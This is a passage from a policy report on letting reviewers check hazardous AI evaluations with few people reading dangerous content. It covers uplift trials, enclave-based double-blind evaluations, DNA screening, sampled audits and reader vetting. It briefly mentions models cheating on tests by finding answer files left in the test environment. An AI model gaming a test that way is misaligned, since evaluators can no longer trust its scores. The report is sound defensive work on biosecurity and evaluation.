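The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without.

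When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a doubling. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were signs of partial progress, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

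The internet-only group is at least as informative about how much remembered text would help. Its members could look up published protocols for eight weeks, and more than 90% still failed to complete the core tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that written instructions alone don't help most novices very much. But more than half of the group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

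A later analysis of the same trial makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and method before assembling anything. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, so most seemed to have failed for lack of hands-on skill.

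Many of the 56, however, had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. The analysts found that only 29 had combined the right pieces with the right method in their final attempts. The success rate for the laboratory work could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. It might have been lower for the others, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, 31 of the 60 went wrong at a point where a correct written answer could have helped them, and the AI models had often given them incorrect advice.

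This matters for the example package because its answer key contains correct answers by specialists. The novices in the trial had public web pages and, in one group, unreliable AI advice. Someone who got a verified answer from a reader of the key would have an advantage over those novices at the kind of step where many of them failed. No trial has measured that advantage, and it would vary with the question.

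Hands-on skill matters less when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts had tried four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The study was small and did not test whether anyone could carry out the answers in a laboratory.

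The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two studies and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. A specialist sorting an evaluation should therefore record the skill an attacker would need to use each dangerous part. A novice would lose much of the value of an answer that takes months of laboratory practice to use, but much less of the value of one that completes a design on a computer or gives working steps for a cyberattack.

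Developers' own trials often stop at the planning stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study of whether an early version of the AI model Beam helped novices more than another model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Participants did not know which model they were using. The study involved no laboratory work, so it could not test manual skill, access to materials or whether the plans would have succeeded. Its results were not statistically significant. An outsider checking the grading would presumably have to read the plans, and a study this small may have produced few enough to remember.

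All the evidence from physical laboratories is also ageing. One of the Boston trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), calls its result a "mid-2025 snapshot". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect. Forecasts deserve some caution, though, because experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold improvement from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

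Automation could weaken the barrier in another way. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. The person making the request needs less practical skill, because much of it is built into the system. AutoDNA still needed people to set it up, supply it and handle some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a laboratory.

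A designer can reasonably give some weight to the tacit knowledge needed to use an answer when the worry is that the answer will reach a novice. That requirement is much less of a barrier for the readers themselves. The biologist who checks the answer key was hired for her knowledge of the field and may have years of laboratory experience. A well-equipped group that bribes or threatens her for what she remembers may also have the skills already and lack only the answer.

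## Running an evaluation without showing people its contents

An operator can't erase what a reader remembers, but sometimes nobody needs to read the content. Before choosing people to see the example package, its designer should ask what the university team needs to find out, and whether a computer could produce the answer instead. Systems that do something like this already exist for medical records, DNA orders and AI evaluations.

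### Writing code against dummy data

OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on the records that family doctors in England keep about their patients. By the end of 2024 it covered 58 million patient records and 181 projects, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). Earlier attempts to collect such records in a central database and send them to researchers had caused so much concern that three million people opted out. The platform's designers also thought removing names from the records gave patients too little protection, so they arranged for researchers to work without seeing any records.

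The Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY works* (2025) describes the procedure. A researcher with an approved project starts with dummy data, which are randomly generated and describe no real person. On her own computer, she writes a program to select and analyse the patients she is interested in, and tests it on the dummy data until it runs. She then submits it to OpenSAFELY, which runs it on the real records inside a secure data centre. She can view the resulting tables and graphs there, but at least two trained people must check that an output reveals nothing about any individual before she can take it away. A public website lists who ran which job and when.

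Suppose she wants to know whether patients on a certain drug have more strokes. The dummy data will give her a meaningless answer, but a program that counts strokes correctly in invented patients should also count them correctly in real ones.

A statistician on the university team could work the same way. The developer would write a dummy package with the same layout as the real one but with questions about a harmless topic such as cooking. She would use it to write a program that counts how often the graders marked a refusal as a failure, or how often two graders disagreed. The developer would run the program on the real transcripts and send her the percentages, so she could check the grading without learning anything that could help an attacker.

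But her program can only look for problems she has already thought of. The Bennett Institute considers this an advantage in medical research, because it encourages people to settle on a hypothesis before seeing any results. It is a handicap when looking for faults in an evaluation, because many of them are unexpected. She would also have to trust the developer to run her program on the genuine files.

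### Comparing DNA orders with a secret list

Companies that make DNA to order want to avoid supplying the parts of a dangerous virus. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders against a list of controlled sequences. Customers and the service both need secrecy, because an order may be a trade secret and anyone who knew exactly what the service looks for could alter an order to get past it.

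Scientists and regulators choose the controlled sequences. Software cuts these into short overlapping pieces, adds variants that would probably still work, and removes any piece that also occurs in harmless sequences. It then turns each remaining piece into a hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for the same piece but is very hard to reverse. If the DNA company hashes the customer's order in the same way, a computer can look for matches without access to either original.

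Plain hashes would be easy to crack, because someone could hash every likely piece and look up the results. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into each hash. The company needs a key server to do this, but doesn't want to reveal the order to it. As a simplified example, suppose the piece is the number 7 and the server's key is 3. The company multiplies 7 by a random number, say 5, and sends the server 35. The server multiplies that by 3 and returns 105. The company divides by 5 and gets 21, which is the piece times the key, without revealing the 7. With ordinary multiplication, the company could easily work out the key, so the real system uses a kind of arithmetic that makes this impractical.

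The key servers also limit how many pieces a company can submit, so that it can't reconstruct the list by trying every possibility. SecureDNA splits the key among five servers, any three of which can handle a request together. It changes the key every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three servers between changes.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. The system would have refused about 0.27% of them. Thirty of the refusals were false alarms, all caused by sequences missing from the public database it uses to recognise harmless DNA. The system missed none of the controlled sequences in the test.

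Even so, some people had to read hazardous material. Experts drew up the list, and the researchers checked the flagged sequences by hand to find out which were false alarms. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to do without expert review. In the summer of 2009, two large manufacturers proposed checking orders automatically against a preselected list that they would keep updating, with no human analysis. This was faster and cheaper, but critics thought it less effective than what many firms already did, and the manufacturers dropped it by September. SecureDNA doesn't need a person to check each order, largely because the experts and the software do more of the work in advance.

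The method works well for checking whether two strings match exactly. An evaluator could use something similar to find out whether a model's training data included her test questions, without showing them to the developer. It would be much less useful for marking answers, because a model can word a correct explanation in hundreds of ways, and each wording has a different hash. Hashing also wouldn't hide the answers to multiple-choice questions, because someone could try all four options.

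### How a double-blind evaluation works

To test a model, a computer has to process the questions and the model's weights in full. A hardware enclave lets it do so while hiding both from people. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how to use this protection to build a double-blind evaluation.

Hiding an evaluation's contents starts with memory encryption. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician at the cloud company who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

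The evaluator needs to know what software the enclave is running before she uploads the questions, because encryption does little to protect them if that software sends them to someone else. She finds out through attestation, a signed report of what the enclave has loaded. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the basic system code up to the application, and signs the hashes with a key that only it holds. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator compares the hashes with the ones she expected. She also sends a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can fool her with an old one.

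A matching hash proves only that the enclave is running a particular piece of software. Someone still has to read the source code to see whether it is safe, and rebuild the software to confirm that this code produces the same hash.

The model's owner and the evaluator then each upload their code and secret material, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. They can develop this code using mock versions of each other's material, much as OpenSAFELY's researchers use dummy data. Either side can hide lines that contain trade secrets if those lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

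Finally, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to the agreed party. The result could be a single percentage or the full text of every answer. The choice between these matters more than any other part of the design when the danger lies in what people learn, because encryption no longer protects the text once the enclave releases it for someone to read.

The arrangement depends on trust in the hardware and the software inside. Trask and colleagues say the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the basic protection. A flaw in any layer of the software could also undermine it.

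### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI developer Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot put no real secrets at risk because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the public dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

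With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The pilot hid the model's weights but not its architecture, or internal design. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe this and the use of only a simple benchmark as significant limitations.

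On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with real secrets on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the approvals. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

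The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of its AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in that country. The AILuminate test ran on Google Cloud, using an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory.

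The 2026 report puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 post on NVIDIA's technical blog rather than measured in the pilot. The report identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Larger models would also need many linked processors, and Trask and colleagues had already warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between processors might leak information about a model.

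The report discloses several security gaps. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the engineers couldn't remove without a lot of work, so nobody could inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

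This last gap matters because the prompts were supposed to be hidden from Google, which supplied the model, the cloud, some uninspected code and part of the proof that the setup was sound. Nothing suggests that it looked at the prompts, but AVERI had to rely on Google's honesty more than the term "double-blind" implies. An evaluator with more dangerous questions might reasonably insist on another company's cloud and an independent attestation service.

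### Who still reads in a double-blind evaluation

The pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) was mainly meant to keep test questions from the model's developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. Isaac and colleagues compare a developer who has the questions to a student who sees an exam in advance. They expect the method to become more important for sensitive evaluations, such as those on cybersecurity. But Bucknall and colleagues treat contamination and harmful content as separate reasons to keep a test private, and a method that deals with contamination may only partly deal with harmful content.

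A properly secured double-blind evaluation would help in some cases. For example, a government laboratory that has written questions based on secret intelligence about weapons could test a company's model without anyone at the company learning what it asked. The laboratory's staff already know the questions, so the test would not expose the questions to anyone new.

The report's diagram of the method shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but in the actual test, AVERI decrypted the prompts and outputs, and its staff graded the outputs. If the model had given real help with a weapon, those staff would have read it.

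People who read a new transcript may see nothing dangerous, since the model may have refused the worst requests, but nobody can be sure of that beforehand. A reader may learn very little from a prompt that asks for help with an attack but could learn a lot from a full answer, which doesn't exist until the test has run. An operator can sort old transcripts before deciding who may see them, but it should treat new ones as hazardous until a person or an automated system has checked them.

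The example package raises a different problem because the developer already has all of it, and only the university team might learn something new. The team could still use a hardware enclave to ensure that its programs run on the right files. The developer would first publish a hash of the whole package, committing itself to one version. The enclave could then check that the files matched the hash, run the statistician's program and release only the totals. She would no longer have to take the developer's word that it ran her program properly.

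The hash would also stop the developer from quietly swapping in a better set of transcripts after learning what the team planned to check. But it couldn't show whether the developer had left out embarrassing transcripts before publishing the hash.

### What goes unseen when nobody reads

Suppose the answer key gives the wrong figure for one question and the model gives the right one. The grading program will mark the model wrong. The attestation will correctly show that the approved software ran, but the score will be too low. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

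Encryption can't reveal mistakes in an evaluation, so testers usually look at the material. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the European Union and the United States, published guidance for outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises them to inspect test questions by hand where possible and to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, put a correct answer in the wrong format, or refused so subtly that the score doesn't show it. It may also have cheated, for instance by finding the answers in a file left in the test environment.

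Reading the records can also change how people interpret a result. In the Boston laboratory trial, only a later reading of the chats and notebooks showed how many people had used the wrong DNA pieces or method. A program could have found this too, but only if someone had already suspected these mistakes.

Hiding an evaluation's contents from the developer also has drawbacks. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff on an outside audit of one of the company's models. After reading the final report, the staff realised they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' approach. A developer that sees neither the questions nor the responses can't point out that a badly worded prompt made its model look weak, or fix a dangerous answer. Bucknall and colleagues think independence may justify losing some collaboration, and suggest giving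 evaluators more information about the model instead.

### Grading by machine and auditing a sample

Another AI model could replace the human grader. It would run inside the enclave with the answer key and grading rules, mark every response and release only the grades. AVERI's staff graded responses by hand. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate normally uses specialised models, outside an enclave, to decide which responses break its rules.

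Machine graders make mistakes. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists errors by its evaluator models among the benchmark's sources of uncertainty. The international guidance allows AI graders but says testers should compare their grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It adds that automating can push testers towards what a machine can easily score, which may not be what they most want to measure. The guidance does not cover tests that require a specialist's judgement, and many questions about weapons probably require it.

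For example, the machine grader might pass 90 of the model's answers to the 300 questions in the example package, or 30%. To audit that score, the enclave picks 60 questions at random, and specialists mark the answers themselves. The machine had passed 18 of the 60. The specialists pass 24, because the machine had wrongly failed eight answers and wrongly passed two. The machine's score was therefore ten percentage points too low in the sample, and the best estimate for the whole test rises from 30% to 40%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

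The same specialists could look for errors in the answer key. If 15 of the 300 answers were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If the specialists recognised the error, the team would know that the key had a problem.

Reading 60 questions instead of 300 reduces a reviewer's exposure by four-fifths. But if 30 of the 300 answers are dangerous, the sample will contain about six of them, and five minutes on each is long enough to learn them. The developer could leave the dangerous answers out of the sample, but then nobody would check the most important part of the test.

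A better plan is to divide the answer key. Ordinary reviewers can check all 270 harmless answers, which leaves only the 30 dangerous ones to sample. But sampling works badly on such a small group. If three of the 30 were wrong, a specialist who read six would have only a 50% chance of seeing any of the errors. To raise that to about 89%, she would have to read 15, and by then she might as well read all 30. Sampling saves much less reading when the dangerous part is short than when there is a lot of material.

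Having the specialist answer the 30 questions herself, without seeing the key, would reduce the exposure further. A program could then compare her answers with the key and show her which ones matched, and someone would have to read the key only where they differed. She would still learn from each match that her answer was probably right. This approach would take more of her time and would work only if she already knew the subject well enough to answer.

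Transcripts need a different approach, because the important ones may be rare. If ten of the 2,000 transcripts contain real help, a random sample of 100 has only about a 40% chance of including at least one. An AI scanner could search them all for passages that look dangerous. A specialist would then need to read only those passages and a small random sample of the rest. The international guidance supports using scanners on large sets, again with human checks on a sample. The drawback is that the specialist would mainly read the most dangerous passages in the package.

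A more capable AI model might also be able to replace the specialist. It could probably catch many errors in the answer key, and if several models' answers differed from the key in the same way, that would be a good reason to recheck it. Nobody would have to read the answers the models agreed on. But models may share the same mistakes, and a model with strong safeguards might refuse to discuss the answers. If the developer supplied the checking model, the university team would be relying on the company whose work it was meant to check. The team could avoid that problem by choosing a model with public weights and running it inside the enclave, but it would still need some human judgements to show that the model was good at this job.

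### Deciding what needs a reader

The designer can now go through the example package and separate what a program can check from what a person has to read.

| Item | What a program could check | What would still need a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Biological measurements | Nearly all statistical work, including training a model inside the enclave | A few odd records that might be errors |
| Transcripts | Refusals, formatting errors, signs of cheating and passages that look dangerous | The flagged passages and a random sample of the rest |
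| Questions and answers | Agreement between graders, and whether a few questions drive the result | Whether the dangerous answers are correct |
| Threat model | Very little | Whether the route to harm is realistic and whether the test covers it |
| Scores | Whether the grades add up to the reported totals | Whether they support the developer's conclusion |

The table of measurements benefits most from this approach. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep such data masked throughout a research project, but even partial masking would mean very few people saw individual records. The threat model benefits least because it is only two pages long and the team mainly wants to know whether an expert would find it convincing.

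Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This is less elegant than a hardware enclave and may be hard to negotiate, because the developer would have to give up some control. It also requires someone to read the hazardous material. But for 30 dangerous answers, a few transcript passages and a two-page threat model, one or two trusted specialists might check the content better than any of the automated methods. The university team could then receive their verdict without reading the material.

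## Choosing who may read, and how few

A reader learns the content as soon as she reads it, so later controls can't prevent that. Two of the Five Safes, safe people and safe projects, apply before she reads. They still work for hazardous content and have to provide most of the protection, but both need changes.

### What she could do with it

Enclaves mostly vet applicants for competence and honesty. SOMAR, for example, asks for an advanced degree, an employer that will sign the agreement, and evidence that the applicant can look after sensitive data. These criteria also make sense for the biologist who will check the dangerous answers in the example package. If she is incompetent, the developer will have exposed the answers without getting a proper check.

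Enclave vetting doesn't assess what an analyst could do with the knowledge she gains. Whether she knows how to grow a virus hardly matters for a health survey, but it matters a great deal for the answer key to a hazardous AI evaluation. The people best able to spot a wrong answer are usually also the best able to use a right one. Less skilled readers would pose less danger, but they couldn't check the answers.

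One useful way to compare candidates is by how much each would learn from the content. A scientist who has worked for ten years in a government biodefence laboratory may learn almost nothing from thirty answers in her own field, while a bright doctoral student from a neighbouring field might find all thirty new. Enclaves treat experience as a sign of competence, but with hazardous content it also limits the extra risk of giving someone access. But people with this knowledge often work for governments or have advised AI developers, so the university team may have to rely on someone it doesn't regard as independent.

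Vetting should also cover who could put pressure on an applicant. A spy service might threaten her relatives abroad or offer to pay her debts. University research offices have little experience of such checks and may handle them badly, for instance by rejecting everyone from certain countries.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend security screening for outside evaluators, approval based on need, and levels of access that depend on clearance or the scope of the test. They wrote the framework for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts.

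The framework mainly aims to protect the model from theft and tampering. It rates evaluation data and results among the least risky things to share and their contribution to "weaponisation" as low, though it notes that threat models could help an attacker choose targets. That may be fair for ordinary test results, but it is too low for an answer key written by weapons specialists. The framework uses "access persistence" to mean an account that stays open after the agreed period, not what readers remember. A developer using the framework for hazardous content would need to add a separate risk for what readers learn.

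### Does she need this item?

An enclave usually approves a project and then gives the researcher a whole dataset. Approval for hazardous content should cover one item at a time, following the principle governments call need-to-know.

Under the American rules for classified information, a person may read a document only if they have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need that particular information for an authorised task. Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance because he helped maintain a classified network, but nobody had effectively limited what he could read on it. He looked up intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his work and shared them in online chat groups. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

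For each item in the example package, an applicant should say which of the developer's claims she could test by reading it, and why she couldn't test that claim otherwise. The statistician checking whether graders counted refusals as failures doesn't need the answer key. The biologist needs the thirty dangerous answers but has no obvious reason to read the 1,990 transcripts in which the model refused or failed.

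Reviewers often find faults where they didn't expect them, so a developer that approves only narrow requests could steer a reviewer away from the weakest part of its test, perhaps without meaning to. At least one outside reader should therefore have a full list of the package's contents and be able to ask for anything on it. If the developer refuses a request, it should have to give its reasons in writing.

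### How the risk grows with each reader

Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of misusing the content or disclosing it to someone who shouldn't have it. She then has a 99.5% chance of doing neither. If readers act independently, the chance that all ten members of a group keep the content safe is 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times, or 95.1%. That leaves a 4.9% chance of at least one leak. With *n* readers, each with a chance *p* of leaking, the formula is:

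risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per reader | 3 readers | 10 readers | 50 readers | 200 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

The 0.5% is only an illustration. Nobody has good data on how often people leak hazardous evaluation content, and the table shows how much the answer depends on that guess. Ten readers at 0.5% carry the same risk as fifty at 0.1%, so a developer could get from 22% to 4.9% either by making its readers five times as trustworthy or by having a fifth as many. The developer can verify only the second change, by counting its readers, because it has no way to confirm that better vetting made them five times as trustworthy.

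The risk also depends on how long the content stays dangerous. If that is 20 years, and each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any one year, the risk of a leak from ten readers is 63%, the same as from 200 readers in a single year.

Real readers aren't fully independent, which can raise or lower the risk. If ten readers work for the same organisation and the only danger is a break-in to its computers, the risk may be no higher for ten than for one. But if each reader also has a separate 0.5% chance of leaking, and the chance of a break-in is 3%, the chance of at least one leak is 7.7%. Splitting the ten between two organisations, each with a 3% chance of a break-in, raises it to 10.5%.

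AI evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026), which tests models for several leading developers, disclosed two security incidents that it called near-misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either incident. But a successful attack on a shared system could expose everything its readers had stored there, even if all of them were trustworthy.

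Readers also influence each other. Two colleagues who have both seen an answer may feel free to discuss it over lunch, where a third can overhear. Members of a small group may be more careful, since a leak would leave only a few suspects. The developer will probably pick the people it trusts most first, so the fiftieth reader may be riskier than the fifth. These effects make small groups look better than the formula suggests.

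The formula can also help test a developer's excuses for refusing outside reviewers. Suppose 40 of its own employees have read the dangerous answers. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the risk of a leak is already 18.2%. Adding three outside reviewers with the same chance would raise it to 19.4%. A developer that finds the extra 1.2 percentage points intolerable should explain why it let 40 employees read the answers, and could reduce the risk much more by showing them to fewer staff in future.

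### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944. By then he had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for about three years. In June 1945, weeks before the first test of a plutonium bomb, he gave his courier a description of its design. He confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers deciphered old Soviet messages that pointed to him.

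MI5, the British security service, had considered his case several times. Its files included a report from the German authorities that he was a communist, but MI5 gave it little weight because the Nazis accused many refugees of the same thing. The Americans relied on British assurances about him.

An enclave's membership committee would probably have approved Klaus Fuchs. He was an excellent physicist with an impeccable employer, and his colleagues thought him quiet and conscientious. He spied for the Soviet Union out of political conviction, so a check on his finances would have found little. A need-to-know rule wouldn't have stopped him either, because his group at Los Alamos was calculating how the plutonium bomb would implode, and he needed the secret to do his job, just as a biologist working on a hazardous AI evaluation needs the answers.

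Fuchs wasn't the only spy at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist, also gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, and neither man knew about the other. David Greenglass, an army machinist at the laboratory, confessed to spying in 1950, and in 2019 historians identified a fourth Soviet spy there, Oscar Seborer. Several thousand people worked at the laboratory during the war, so the known spies made up roughly one in a thousand, which would put Los Alamos near the top row of the table. But Fuchs and Hall belonged to the much smaller group who understood the bomb's physics, and the rate in that group must have been higher. There may also have been spies whom nobody caught.

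One wartime laboratory is a poor basis for estimating how modern reviewers would behave. Most of the people who knew the bomb's design kept it secret, and better vetting might have caught Fuchs. But two governments with far more investigative power than any university approved him while he was already spying, and one spy was enough to give away the design. Enclave designers should assume that vetting lowers the risk from each reader without removing it, and should also keep the number of readers small.

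### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

There are options between publishing everything and showing it to nobody. American officials looked for one during the dispute over bird flu research. In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers by groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. That December, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The government would find a way to give those details to scientists with a legitimate need.

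In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, public health officials and others in Geneva. They saw no quick way to settle who would hold the details of the bird flu research, who would qualify to see them and who would decide. Many groups had a good claim to access, including laboratories in countries with bird flu outbreaks, which could check local viruses for the same mutations.

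Holding back the details also raised legal problems. American export controls largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, so withholding details could have brought the papers under those controls and made them harder to share with foreign laboratories. Officials worried, too, that freedom-of-information requests might force the government to release whatever it held.

In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers came out in May and June. The lack of an access scheme was one reason the board changed its mind. The board had also heard more about the benefits for disease surveillance, and the revised Fouchier paper made clearer that ferrets spreading the virus through the air were less likely to die from it than people had feared.

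Full publication allowed full scrutiny after a delay of several months, but it gave up all control over who learned the details. An AI developer can avoid making the same choice in a hurry by appointing readers and settling the legal questions before it runs a dangerous test.

### Applying to a committee

Scientists at Microsoft and their partners had more time to prepare. In late 2023 they found a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders for dangerous proteins. They worked on it in secret with the companies and other organisations for ten months and delayed publication until most had installed a fix. They then had to decide how much to tell everyone else.

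*Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. Journals usually require enough detail for other scientists to check the work, but the researchers had reason to withhold that detail because it would also let others repeat the study.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a solution in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS divides them into tiers by how dangerous they are, from low-risk summaries to critical software. A scientist who wants access gives her identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. If the committee approves, she signs an agreement that is tailored to the material and includes nondisclosure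 terms.

IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over the scheme if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, so the scheme doesn't depend on yearly payments from the company. *Science* accepted the paper on these terms, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

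The scheme allows much more scrutiny than a secret report would, because a qualified scientist who doubts the results can apply for the data and repeat the analysis. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues later used the same application process for the supplementary data of their follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026).

A critic may still wonder whether the committee is neutral. Microsoft endowed IBBIS, the organisation that decides who may check Microsoft's work, and someone from IBBIS co-wrote the follow-up study. Nothing suggests that the committee has turned away a critic because of these ties. If it published the number of applications, approvals and refusals, with a general reason for each refusal, outsiders could watch for bias.

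The committee also has no obvious limit on how many applicants it can approve. It may approve each one for good reasons and end up with 200 readers. That may be acceptable for data that thousands of laboratories need to test their own software. But checking the example package's thirty dangerous answers doesn't take 200 people, so its designer should set a maximum first and make applicants compete for the places.

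### When only officials may read

Governments can restrict access much more tightly by classifying the material. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies would use this process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualify.

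The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't define when sharing is appropriate. Officials therefore decide who needs to know. That may protect the content well, because people with clearances face criminal penalties for leaks and governments have secure places to read it. But a researcher who thinks the threshold is too high or the test is badly designed may have no way to check.

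The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Ten readers sharing one vulnerable computer system face the same problem on a smaller scale.

Secrecy can also spread beyond the dangerous details. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government unit that tests AI models, had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd cited press reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

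If the reports were right, the halt went well beyond limiting particular items to people who needed to know them. A finding that a model has serious security weaknesses can be useful to the public without showing how to exploit them. A developer could make the same mistake by classifying a whole evaluation because of a few dangerous pages.

The drawbacks of secrecy are an old concern in American science policy. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) describes a Cold War committee that considered whether open physics research was helping the Soviet missile programme. The committee preferred to seek security through open scientific achievement instead of secrecy, even where nuclear weapons were concerned. This is a good argument against closing off a whole field, but a weaker one for publishing thirty specific answers.

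### Readers who vouch for what they saw

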